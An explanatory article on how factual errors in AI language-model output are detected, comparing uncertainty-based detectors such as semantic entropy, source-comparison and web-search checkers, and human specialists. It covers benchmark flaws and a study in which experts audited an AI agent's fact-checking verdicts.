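# Whether people are still needed to catch factual errors in AI output, and for how long

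## What it means to check an AI system's facts, and who does the checking

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is wrong. Researchers usually call such a mistake a hallucination. A plainer term is factual error, which means a statement in AI output that is false, invented, or unsupported by the source it is supposedly based on. The older way to find these errors is to have a person read the output. Engineers have also built programs, called detectors, that label single claims or whole answers as right, wrong or unsupported. Detectors are often AI models themselves.

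People disagree about whether that person is still needed, mostly because both people and AI models make mistakes when checking. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) collected 3,224 answers that three AI models had written from supplied documents, and trained labellers checked each sentence. An AI model acting as judge caught 82% of the flawed answers in the test portion, but 40% of the answers it flagged were not flawed. After two rounds of training, a single labeller chose the right label about 77% of the time. These figures don't clearly show which is more reliable, because the judge ruled on whole answers while the labellers picked one of four labels for each sentence. The judge was also a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may well do better.

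Models have improved a good deal since then. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* described errors that were becoming rarer but harder to spot, such as plausible but wrong citations, or summaries with one wrong detail. Specialists miss them too. The New York Times had just found invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. AI's promoters still promise "a human in the loop", but when software agents work on their own for long stretches, it is hard to say at what point a person would check their work. Checking can also take up the time the tool was supposed to save.

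### Wrong about the source, wrong about the world

A claim can be wrong in two ways, and a check for one may be useless for the other. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) separates faithfulness to a source from factuality about the world. In its example, a news article gives the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as *1988*. An AI summary that repeats the mistake is faithful to the article but factually wrong, while a summary that corrects it is factually right but unfaithful. Which summary is in error depends on what the reader wanted. Someone who asked for an exact account of the article would object to the correction. In other settings, departing from the source helps, as when a summary of a legal document adds a correct principle of law that the document left out.

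Checking a claim against a source is easier than checking it against general knowledge, because all the evidence is in one document or a few. Qi and colleagues point out that general knowledge is hard to collect and encode in full, that facts go out of date, and that a user's question may itself rest on a false premise.

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) sort claims by whether the available evidence supports them, contradicts them or leaves them undetermined. If the task is to stick to a document, a claim that the document doesn't mention fails. But when the task is to be right about the world, a search that finds nothing shows very little, because the claim may be invented or may be true but obscure.

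The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how often leading models get facts wrong. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test of 3,000 open-answer questions, which models answer without tools such as web search. On the late-2026 results page for the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals, so about 12% of its responses were wrong. The remaining 9% or so were partial answers or admissions that it didn't know. The 12% doesn't represent everyday use, because the firm has dropped the questions that had become too easy and a model that can look things up should do better.

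The same page reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%. This means that they almost never gave a wrong answer when they lacked the right one, not that 4% of all their answers were wrong. By the arithmetic above, Fable 5.2's rate is somewhere over half. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy measured so far but guessed more often than its predecessor when it didn't know, and that the two effects cancelled out.

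### Three families of detector

Some detectors measure the model's uncertainty. The simplest kind reads the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words. Another asks the model the same question several times and compares the answers, on the theory that a model will repeat a date it has learned and vary one it is making up. Others read the model's internal activity, which outsiders can't access in a closed model. These methods need no outside evidence, so they work where no reference exists. But *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) acknowledges that they can fail when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. For example, a summariser that copies "1988" from its source article will probably copy it on every run.

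A second approach compares the output with a given document. The detector checks whether the document supports each statement, often using a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some versions turn the output into questions, answer them from the document and check whether the answers match. This approach suits summaries and chatbots that retrieve documents and then answer from them, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, every detector did worse once the document passed 5,000 characters, which is only a couple of pages. The larger limit is that the detector treats the document as correct, so even one that works perfectly will pass the summary with "1988" and flag the one with "1989".

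Detectors that search for evidence come closest to what a human fact-checker does. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists the usual steps: split the output into individual facts, verify each one against outside knowledge, and combine the results into a score. The evidence may come from Wikipedia, a specialist database such as PubMed for medicine, or a live web search. This is the family of detectors with a decent chance of catching "1988", because a list of Swift's albums would show the error. But each step can go wrong. Belikova and Rykov note that how a detector splits a text determines which claims it checks, and so affects its score. If a search returns several documents, the detector has to pick the relevant one. Some systems skip the search and ask an AI model for the background facts, and Qi and colleagues warn that these systems may then use one falsehood to confirm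 another. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) credits reference-based checks with precise judgments that others can audit, but only where suitable reference material exists, which rules out most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting.

### Counting what a check catches

Four numbers measure how well a check works, whether software or a person does it. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 claims, of which 200 are wrong, and flags some of the 10,000 and passes the rest.

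Suppose a detector checks 10,000 claims, 200 of which are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the detector flags. At 90% recall, it flags 180 and misses 20. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags. At 5%, it flags 490 of the 9,800 correct claims. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, here 180 out of 670, or 27%. The residual error rate is the share of unflagged claims that are wrong, here 20 out of 9,330, or 0.21%.

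So nearly three out of four of the detector's alarms are false, even though its figures sound respectable and it is working as intended. This happens because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, and flagging even a small share of the correct claims produces more false alarms than true ones.

Now suppose that the AI model improves and its errors become ten times rarer, while the detector stays the same.

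| | 200 wrong in 10,000 | 20 wrong in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 180 | 18 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 2 |
| Correct claims flagged | 490 | 499 |
| Precision | 27% | 3.5% |
| Residual error rate | 0.21% | 0.02% |

The output that passes now contains a tenth as many errors, but the flags are nearly useless to the person checking them, who must go through 517 claims to find 18 errors. If *p* is the share of claims that are wrong, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). As *p* shrinks, precision falls towards zero unless *f* shrinks too. To bring precision back to 27%, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%.

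A false-alarm rate of 5% is optimistic compared with some published tests. The precision, recall and accuracy that Chen and colleagues report for their AI judge imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 29%. With that rate and the judge's recall of 82%, precision in the first column of the table would be about 5%.

A detector's recall and false-alarm rate also change from one job to the next. Belikova and Rykov argue that a score describes a detector together with the test used, and that scores from different tests are often not comparable. Results from Chen and colleagues support this. They scored detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. After training on examples from each test, one detector scored 0.996 on a collection for which an AI model had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two collections of errors that models had made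 unprompted. A claim that a detector is 99% accurate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the errors in its test came from.

### Four jobs under the name of human oversight

Someone has to decide which answers are correct, and someone has to handle the answers flagged as possible errors. "Human oversight" covers at least four jobs, including these two, and a person could give up one while keeping another.

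The first job is to label the ground truth, the set of labels that testers take as correct when they score a detector or a reviewer. Good labels are expensive. In the first round of their labelling, Chen and colleagues gave each sentence to two people, added two more if those disagreed, and then another two if there was still no clear majority. AI labels are much cheaper, but the ones Chen and colleagues tested were right only about three-quarters of the time. An AI judge scored an F1 of 0.93 against those labels and 0.69 against the human ones, so the higher figure mostly reflects one AI model agreeing with another. Human labels can also make detectors better. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that an AI judge improved substantially when it could draw on a pool of errors that people had marked.

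Most people think of checking as reviewing each output. A person reads what the AI system has written, before or after someone uses it, and corrects the errors. The work grows with the volume of output and depends on the reviewer actually reading it. Axios cites a March 2026 paper on service workers who neglected to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

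Auditing involves much less reading. An auditor, who may be a person or an AI system, settles disagreements between earlier checks by comparing their evidence. In a sample audit, people check a random portion of the output instead of all of it. This leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected, but it gives an estimate of how many there are. The estimate is less reliable when errors are rare. At the residual rate of 0.21% from the example, a sample of 500 passed claims would contain about one error on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Auditors can also choose cases by risk. Qi and colleagues suggest software that estimates how severe a suspected error would be and reserves expert review for the highest-risk cases.

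Being responsible for a document is different from checking it. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for it even if she hasn't read every citation, and the same is true of a doctor and a patient's record. A better detector may make this responsibility easier to bear, but it can't remove it, because laws and professional rules determine who answers for the harm from a missed error, however rare such errors are. A person could therefore remain fully responsible for work even if software did all of the reading.

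Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output and overlook evidence against it, can make a second check worth less than it appears in any of these jobs. A reviewer who has watched a detector pass thousands of correct claims may also approve the 20 wrong ones it missed, which were the only ones her review was needed to catch.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same claims, so the second checker catches little that the first missed. If two checkers each miss 20 of 200 factual errors, about 2 will get past both when their mistakes are independent, and all 20 will when they miss the same ones.

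## Detectors that measure a model's own uncertainty

In June 2024, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues at the University of Oxford published *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which describes a way to catch some of a language model's errors without looking anything up. The method targets answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In the paper's example, a model answers the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib several times. It sometimes names the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. Only the random numbers that the software uses to pick each word change between tries, and an answer that depends on those is probably a guess.

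The models in that study are now far out of date. But later researchers kept comparing new methods against semantic entropy, so there is an unusual amount of evidence about how well it works.

### From ten answers to one number

The software puts the same question to the model ten times. It then sorts the answers into groups that mean the same thing, by the rule that two answers belong together if each implies the other. A second language model makes that judgment. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" go into one group, whereas older measures that looked at exact wording counted them as three different answers and so mistook variety of phrasing for doubt. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

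*H* = −Σ *p*(*C*) log *p*(*C*)

Here *p*(*C*) is the probability that an answer falls in group *C*, the sum runs over all the groups, and the logarithm is natural. The fuller version estimates *p*(*C*) from the probabilities the model assigned to its words. A simpler version just counts the answers in each group, so it also works on closed models. Farquhar and colleagues found that it did about as well.

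Suppose that someone asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model says 1931 five times, 1932 three times and 1937 twice.

| Answer | Times given | *p*(*C*) | −*p*(*C*) log *p*(*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.347 |
| 1932 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| 1937 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.030 |

The entropy is about 1.03 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For ten answers, it can range from 0, when they all agree, to 2.30, when they all differ. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every answer that scores above it.

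Longer texts need more steps, because a model that writes a biography twice may begin with the family one time and the career the next. The software splits the text into single claims, writes questions for each one that it would answer, and collects three fresh answers to every question. It then averages the entropy across each claim's questions. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 150 claims that GPT-4 had made about 21 minor public figures, and it worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

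The grouping can go wrong. One test question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The model sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The software treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, which is the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 pairings of a model with a question set, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The 0.79 applies to models answering from memory, because the team withheld the reference passages that came with some of the questions. With the passages, the models made too few mistakes to study.

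A detector with a score like that can still miss many errors. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) tested an approximation of semantic entropy that needs less computation and scored 0.80 on average. When set to flag 10% of the correct answers, it caught 48% of the wrong ones. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims with 200 errors, it would catch 96 errors, miss 104 and raise 980 false alarms at those rates. The error rate among the claims it didn't flag would be about 1.2%, down only slightly from 2%.

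### Errors that a model repeats

If the bridge opened in 1933 but the model answers 1931 all ten times, the answers form one group with a probability of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 and the detector passes the answer. Ten correct answers would have produced the same score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that a model can learn such errors from its training data.

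Repeated errors are not rare. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* reports that about 12% of the errors made by Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on one question set were identical in all ten tries. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how such errors affect detection. They drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, then separated the errors that kept the same meaning throughout from those that varied. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the varying errors, depending on the model and the questions, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on the repeated ones.

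A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, probably because the repeated errors have almost no entropy by construction. Some correct answers vary a little, so the detector rates them as more likely to be wrong than the errors.

This problem may get worse as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). The larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for the ones in use now. If it does, a person who reads only the flagged answers will see a smaller share of the remaining errors as models improve.

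Detectors that read the model's internal activity did better. Tan and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, on that activity. The probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 on the repeated errors, and 0.69 to 0.79 when the training questions came from a different set. So a model's internal activity can reveal an error even when its answers don't vary. Fujikawa and Sato's probe typically added only 0.5% to a model's answering time, while a rival that also sampled and grouped extra answers took 7 to 34 times as long. But probes need training answers that someone has labelled right or wrong.

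### What the retests found

A detector's score depends on the labels used to test it. Many researchers label answers with ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared ROUGE with the judgment of three people on 200 answers, picked to include many on which ROUGE and an AI judge disagreed. According to the people, only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those that the AI judge marked as wrong.

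When Janiak and colleagues rescored six detectors with the AI judge's labels, some scores fell sharply. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own words were to it, fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on one question set with one model. They report this as a 45.9% fall, but they divided the loss by the new, lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%. Semantic entropy held up comparatively well. Its average score over three question sets went from 0.75 to 0.76 for a Llama model and from 0.78 to 0.71 for a Mistral one.

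Answer length did nearly as well as the detectors, because wrong answers tend to be longer. In a slightly different set-up, the average length of the sampled answers scored 0.72 for the Llama model and 0.71 for the Mistral one, against 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. That is a small lead for a method that also has to compare the meanings of ten answers. ROUGE had inflated the scores of any detector that picked up on length, because it marked answers of more than about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) as wrong whatever they contained. When Janiak and colleagues duplicated the sentences in each answer, which added no information, one detection score rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

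Other problems lie in the datasets. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reran 22 detection methods on six datasets. Four of these, HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions, put the correct answer into the prompt next to a wrong one, so a detector can succeed by comparing the two texts. A crude word-matching score with no access to the model reached 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, so the leak is nearly total in HaluEval and only partial in MedHallu and TruthfulQA. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) similarly found that a simple classifier using six surface features of the text, such as word count, scored 0.97 on HaluEval's questions and 0.82 on MedHallu.

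Farquhar and colleagues used none of the four, so the leak doesn't explain their result. Researchers can also avoid the leak by letting a model answer freely and labelling the answers afterwards. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested two datasets built this way, and few methods worked on them. On RAGTruth, where experts had marked errors in answers written from supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. On HaluBench, two probes reached about 0.91, but every method that needed no labelled examples stayed near chance.

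Both results have weaknesses. An AI judge supplied HaluBench's labels, so the probes may partly have learned that judge's quirks. RAGTruth is a harsh test for uncertainty methods because it counts any statement the document doesn't support as an error, and a model can consistently state a fact that the document leaves out. Still, *BEACON* (2026) also reports a lower score on a new test. It puts semantic entropy at 0.60 on its own benchmark, against 0.82 for the best run of its own method, which combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals. Comparisons by a method's inventors tend to favour that method, but 0.60 is still far below the earlier 0.79.

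Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a good benchmark should have:

- errors that models made unprompted
- test labels that people have verified
- long documents
- training labels with realistic mistakes in them
- both contradictions and unsupported additions
- answers from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined had all seven, and the biggest gaps were in long documents and realistic training labels. Their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has all seven, with documents of up to 94,000 characters. But it isn't a neutral sample of errors either, because they gave the labellers more errors to find by choosing questions on which one model's answer had a very low ROUGE score, the measure that Janiak and colleagues had found unreliable. Another weakness in this research is that detectors are tested in different ways. *OpenHalDet*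 (2026) addresses this by running them on 17 datasets with the same prompts, labels and scoring.

Replacing ROUGE with an AI judge doesn't guarantee correct labels, because the judge's instructions can be wrong. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had one person label 900 question-answer pairs as factually right or wrong, and a second person independently label 300 of them. The two agreed at 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then compared seven AI judges' labels with the first person's. When instructed to judge factual correctness, the best three judges reached a kappa between 0.62 and 0.78.

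GPT-5.4, one of those three, fell as low as 0.02 when told to check whether the reference answer supported everything in the model's answer. On one model's 300 answers, it marked 144 correct ones as wrong and missed no errors. Reference answers are often only a few words long, so a correct answer that adds a true detail fails this test. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 0.69 or above under the same instructions, so they mislead some capable judges but not others. Valjakka and colleagues point out that Farquhar and colleagues used a similar rule to label short answers in the original semantic entropy study, asking GPT-4 whether each one meant the same as the expected answer. But Farquhar and colleagues also checked their automatic labels against human ones.

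### Whether a detector must already know the answer

Another, more basic argument against such software is that a detector can't tell that an answer is wrong unless it already has the right one, and a system that had the right answer could have given it. If so, automatic detection is either impossible or pointless, and only a person with independent knowledge can catch the errors.

Semantic entropy is a counterexample. In the bridge example, the detector has no information about when the bridge opened. But the bridge opened in only one year, so at least five of the ten answers must be wrong. That is enough to warn the user, even though the answer they received may be correct.

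The argument is stronger when all ten answers agree. The answers alone don't show whether all ten are right or all ten are wrong, so a check has to use other information, but that information doesn't have to be the right answer. Checking can be much easier than answering. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but anyone with a pencil can quickly confirm that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. Similarly, finding the paper that first reported a result may take a day, while looking up whether a cited paper exists takes a minute. A detector that searches for evidence can therefore confirm or refute a claim it had no information about beforehand.

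For some facts, such as the capital of Burkina Faso, seeing a proposed answer helps little if you don't already know the fact and can't look it up. The closest evidence on whether a weaker model can usefully check a stronger one comes from Tan and colleagues, who studied the repeated errors of a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained probes to detect these errors from the internal activity of other models as those models read its answers. A probe on the original model scored 0.825. Probes on 3-billion-parameter models scored 0.81, and combining one of them with the original raised the score to 0.84 or 0.85.

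Adding a weaker model helped a little, presumably because different models make different mistakes. A large Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had repeated an error. But probes on models with 70 billion parameters or more scored 0.87 on their own, which suggests that greater knowledge still helps a checker.

AI judges now agree closely with people on short questions when given the right answer. Fujikawa and Sato had GPT-5 mini, a small 2025 model, use reference answers to grade responses to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its grades matched human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 responses. It missed only 4 of 873 wrong responses but rejected 83 of 980 right ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

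That figure leaves out 147 answers that the model first judged wrong and then, on a second pass that relied on its own knowledge, judged right. Counting all of them as disagreements would lower agreement to 88.3%. Valjakka and colleagues got a similar result from the same model on a different mix of questions. When instructed to judge factual correctness, it disagreed with the human labels on 124 of 900 answers (86% agreement).

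Software can therefore do much of the ground-truth labelling for short questions, if someone supplies the answer key. Catching errors in everyday use is harder, because a person who asks a chatbot something they don't know has no key. Even with one, a judge with GPT-5 mini's error rates would catch 199 of the 200 errors in the example of 10,000 claims, but it would also flag about 830 correct claims.

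## Experts and AI agents checking research reports

In March 2024, Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a detector called SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE searches the web, so it doesn't need an answer key. They reported that it was right more often than the people who had labelled the same facts.

In SAFE, an AI model carries out every step. It splits a text into single facts, rewrites vague references so that each fact makes sense on its own, and drops facts that are irrelevant to the question. It then searches Google for each remaining fact, several times if necessary, and decides whether the search-result snippets support it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) mentions the objection that the relevance step also discards many claims that SAFE could have verified.

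The people in the comparison were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. SAFE agreed with them on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues rechecked 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If those 100 were typical, only SAFE was right on about 21% of all the facts, and only the crowd workers were right on at most 7%. SAFE also cost less than a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

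Those facts came from short biographies, where a single web page is often enough to check a fact. Deep research reports are harder to check. AI agents write them by searching the literature and combining many sources, and one sentence may compare results from several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE on 621 sentences from such reports, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the underlying model. SAFE labelled only 55.9% correctly and rejected 59% of the sentences that the literature supported.

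SAFE reads only snippets, whereas the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper. When a search finds nothing useful, detectors of this type tend to label the claim unsupported. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by nine AI research agents, reports a similar problem with a program that traces each number to its origin. Most of the claims the program couldn't certify were in fact traceable.

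Huang and colleagues also scored SAFE strictly, counting a whole sentence as rejected if SAFE rejected any one fact in it. If its mistakes were independent, a detector that wrongly rejects one correct fact in five would reject 59% of correct four-fact sentences (1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59).

### Specialists on their own

Huang and colleagues needed correct labels to score detectors on these reports, so they first tested whether specialists could supply them. They recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. They preferred students because more senior researchers had often been less attentive to fine detail in a pilot.

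Each specialist wrote six research questions in their own area. Three AI systems wrote the reports, and the specialist chose the three they felt most confident about. The final test set has 15 reports, which implies that only five specialists took part.

The specialists judged about 40 sentences per report, chosen because they were important or likely to be wrong. In all, 143 of these were hidden test claims with known answers. Huang and colleagues made 120 of them by planting an error in a real sentence. In one, they changed the frequency of antibiotic resistance genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. In another, they swapped the findings of two papers. In a third, they changed a trait from "among the factors" behind better listening scores to the primary factor. The other 23 were narrow, cited claims that an AI model and then a person had checked against the source.

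The specialists judged 87 of the 143 claims correctly, or 60.8%, though they had reported high confidence and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. Because 120 of the claims were wrong, rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. Most of the specialists' mistakes therefore came from accepting wrong claims. They caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many of the 23 correct claims they judged correctly.

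Lack of time is one likely reason. Building the full set of 944 claims, including a separate set from computer science, took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes a claim over all the rounds of checking. A single hard claim could take hours. In the pilot, attention faded over long sessions. Adding a second specialist helped less than expected, because even a slight mismatch of field made people slower, less accurate and inclined to defer to the first specialist. The 60.8% measures what specialists do with a realistic amount of time, and they might do better with more.

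### Auditing an agent's verdicts

Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims. Where the agent disagreed with the current label, it submitted its evidence and a written argument. The specialists compared this with the reasoning behind the label and kept whichever was stronger. The team did this three times, with a better agent each time, and didn't tell the specialists how good the agents were. Huang and colleagues call the method audit-then-score, because they score an agent only after the audit has corrected the labels.

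| Round | Agent audited | Accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The same people who had missed so many errors eventually judged 130 of the 143 claims correctly. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an article by members of the team, attributes this to the change of task. A person who labels a claim from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a judgment alone, while an auditor is given two arguments and decides which is better.

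Huang and colleagues also recorded how each specialist changed their answer after seeing the agent's. The percentages below match the first audit round, and the counts come from applying them to the 143 claims.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Specialist after audit | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
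| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The specialists alone were right on 87 claims (61%), and the agent alone was right on 104 (73%). After the audit, the specialists working with the agent were right on 115 (80%), more than either alone.

The specialists showed little automation bias. When the agent was wrong and the specialist had been right, the specialist switched to the agent's answer on 4 of 23 claims. Specialists made the opposite error at a similar rate, rejecting the agent's correct answer on 8 of 40 claims.

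The gain was possible because the specialists and the agent made different mistakes. The specialists got 56 claims wrong and the agent 39. Both were wrong on 16 claims, close to the roughly 15 expected if their mistakes had been independent. The audit corrected none of these 16, as expected from a method that sends only disagreements to the auditor. Choosing perfectly between the specialists' and the agent's answers would have given 127 correct answers. The final number was 130, so the later agents must have helped to correct at least three claims that both had missed.

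### The checker without a person

The team built DeepFact-Eval, the agent used in the last two rounds. It reads the whole report to work out what a sentence means, writes up to five search queries, and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a verdict.

Huang and colleagues scored it on all 621 test claims against the final labels. They reported precision and recall for supported claims, which are converted below into the measures used earlier for detectors. The "caught" column is approximate.

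| Detector | Accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims flagged | Unsupported share of passed claims | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 80% | 59% | 24% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher, GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 22% | 1% | 33% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 56% | 11% | 24% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 76% | 12% | 14% | $1.16 |
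| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 80% | 8% | 12% | Not reported |

SAFE and the best version of DeepFact-Eval caught about the same share of the errors, but SAFE raised far more false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims with 200 errors, each would catch about 160 errors, while SAFE would also flag about 5,800 correct claims and DeepFact-Eval about 800. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent that the team turned into a checker, had the opposite fault and passed nearly every claim.

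Checking claims in groups of ten cuts the cost by more than four-fifths. It also lowers accuracy by seven points and the share of errors caught from about 76% to 56%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss of quality as minor, but the drop in errors caught matters more than the drop in accuracy to someone who relies on the detector to find errors.

Checking a report with 300 claims at $1.16 a claim would cost about $350 at December 2025 prices. People cost more. The specialists earned about $30 an hour on average, so the 25 minutes they spent on each claim across all rounds cost roughly $12.50. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) paid about $7.50 a claim for three professional annotators to check chatbot answers about misleading posts on Japanese social media.

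### Whether the specialists still added anything

In the first audit round, the specialists clearly improved on the agent. The evidence that they did so in the last round is weaker. They scored 90.9% on the 143 known-answer claims while auditing the GPT-5 version of DeepFact-Eval, which scored 87.2% by itself on all 621 claims, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Even a real lead wouldn't show that human judgment was the cause, because by then the specialists had seen evidence from three agents.

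AI auditors got a similar benefit from combining evidence. Huang and colleagues had each of the three agents check the claims alone, then choose between its own verdicts and another agent's. In every pairing, the final verdicts were better than the audited agent's. When the two versions of DeepFact-Eval audited each other, the final verdicts were better than either version's alone. It mattered little whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the auditing, so the available evidence seems to have mattered more than the auditor's skill, since even a better auditor can't use a paper that neither agent found.

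The team also tried a stricter rule, under which a label changed only if both the specialist and an AI auditor agreed. Final accuracy was 90.2% instead of 90.9%, a difference of one claim.

The specialists also had less to do as the audits went on. In the third audit, 182 of the 621 claims still needed expert work, but each took about 30% as long as a claim in the unaided round. Skipping some of the disagreements would have saved more time. Huang and colleagues replayed the rounds as if the specialists had audited only a random portion of the disagreements and left the other labels unchanged. Final accuracy was 89.5% with three-quarters of the disagreements audited, 85.3% with half, and 76.2% with a quarter.

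For future versions of the test set, the team plans to leave most of the auditing to AI and bring in experts for periodic calibration. An audit will start only when a new detector does better on the known-answer claims than the current labels do. Experts will audit the labels again once AI auditors have changed more than 5% of them. The expert audits are meant to catch gradual drift towards the AI systems' habits, such as a preference for the sources they find most easily. The team plans to continue calibrating until the labels match every known answer. Under this plan, people keep two of the four jobs described earlier, maintaining the ground truth and auditing a sample.

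### How far the result can be trusted

The strongest result, the rise from 60.8% to 90.9%, was measured mostly on planted errors. Huang and colleagues based these on mistakes they had seen real systems make, and some closely resemble errors other researchers have found. *Beyond fabrication*, for example, reports that unsupported numbers in AI-written papers are mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. But many natural errors lack the definite answer that a planted error has. One report called reinforcement learning "the most promising approach" to a scheduling problem, and the specialist marked the claim as inconclusive because recent reviews didn't establish it. Results on claims with known answers can't show whether auditing improves judgments like that.

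The specialists' scores probably didn't rise mainly because they became more suspicious in general. About 73% of the claims without planted errors still count as supported in the final labels, so the specialists were not rejecting everything. But the hidden test had only 23 correct claims, so greater suspicion could also have raised their scores.

Some of the gain may have come from the specialists taking a second look at claims they had already judged. People often find mistakes when they return to their own work, and the study had no comparison group that reviewed its earlier judgments without an agent's evidence.

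A different weakness of the 83.4% and 87.2% scores is that they probably overstate how well DeepFact-Eval does compared with SAFE and GPT-Researcher, which took no part in the audits. DeepFact-Eval supplied the arguments in two of the three audits, and whenever a specialist accepted its argument, the label moved towards its verdict. Huang and colleagues then scored DeepFact-Eval against those labels. The 143 known answers were fixed in advance, so only the other 478 labels could be influenced in this way.

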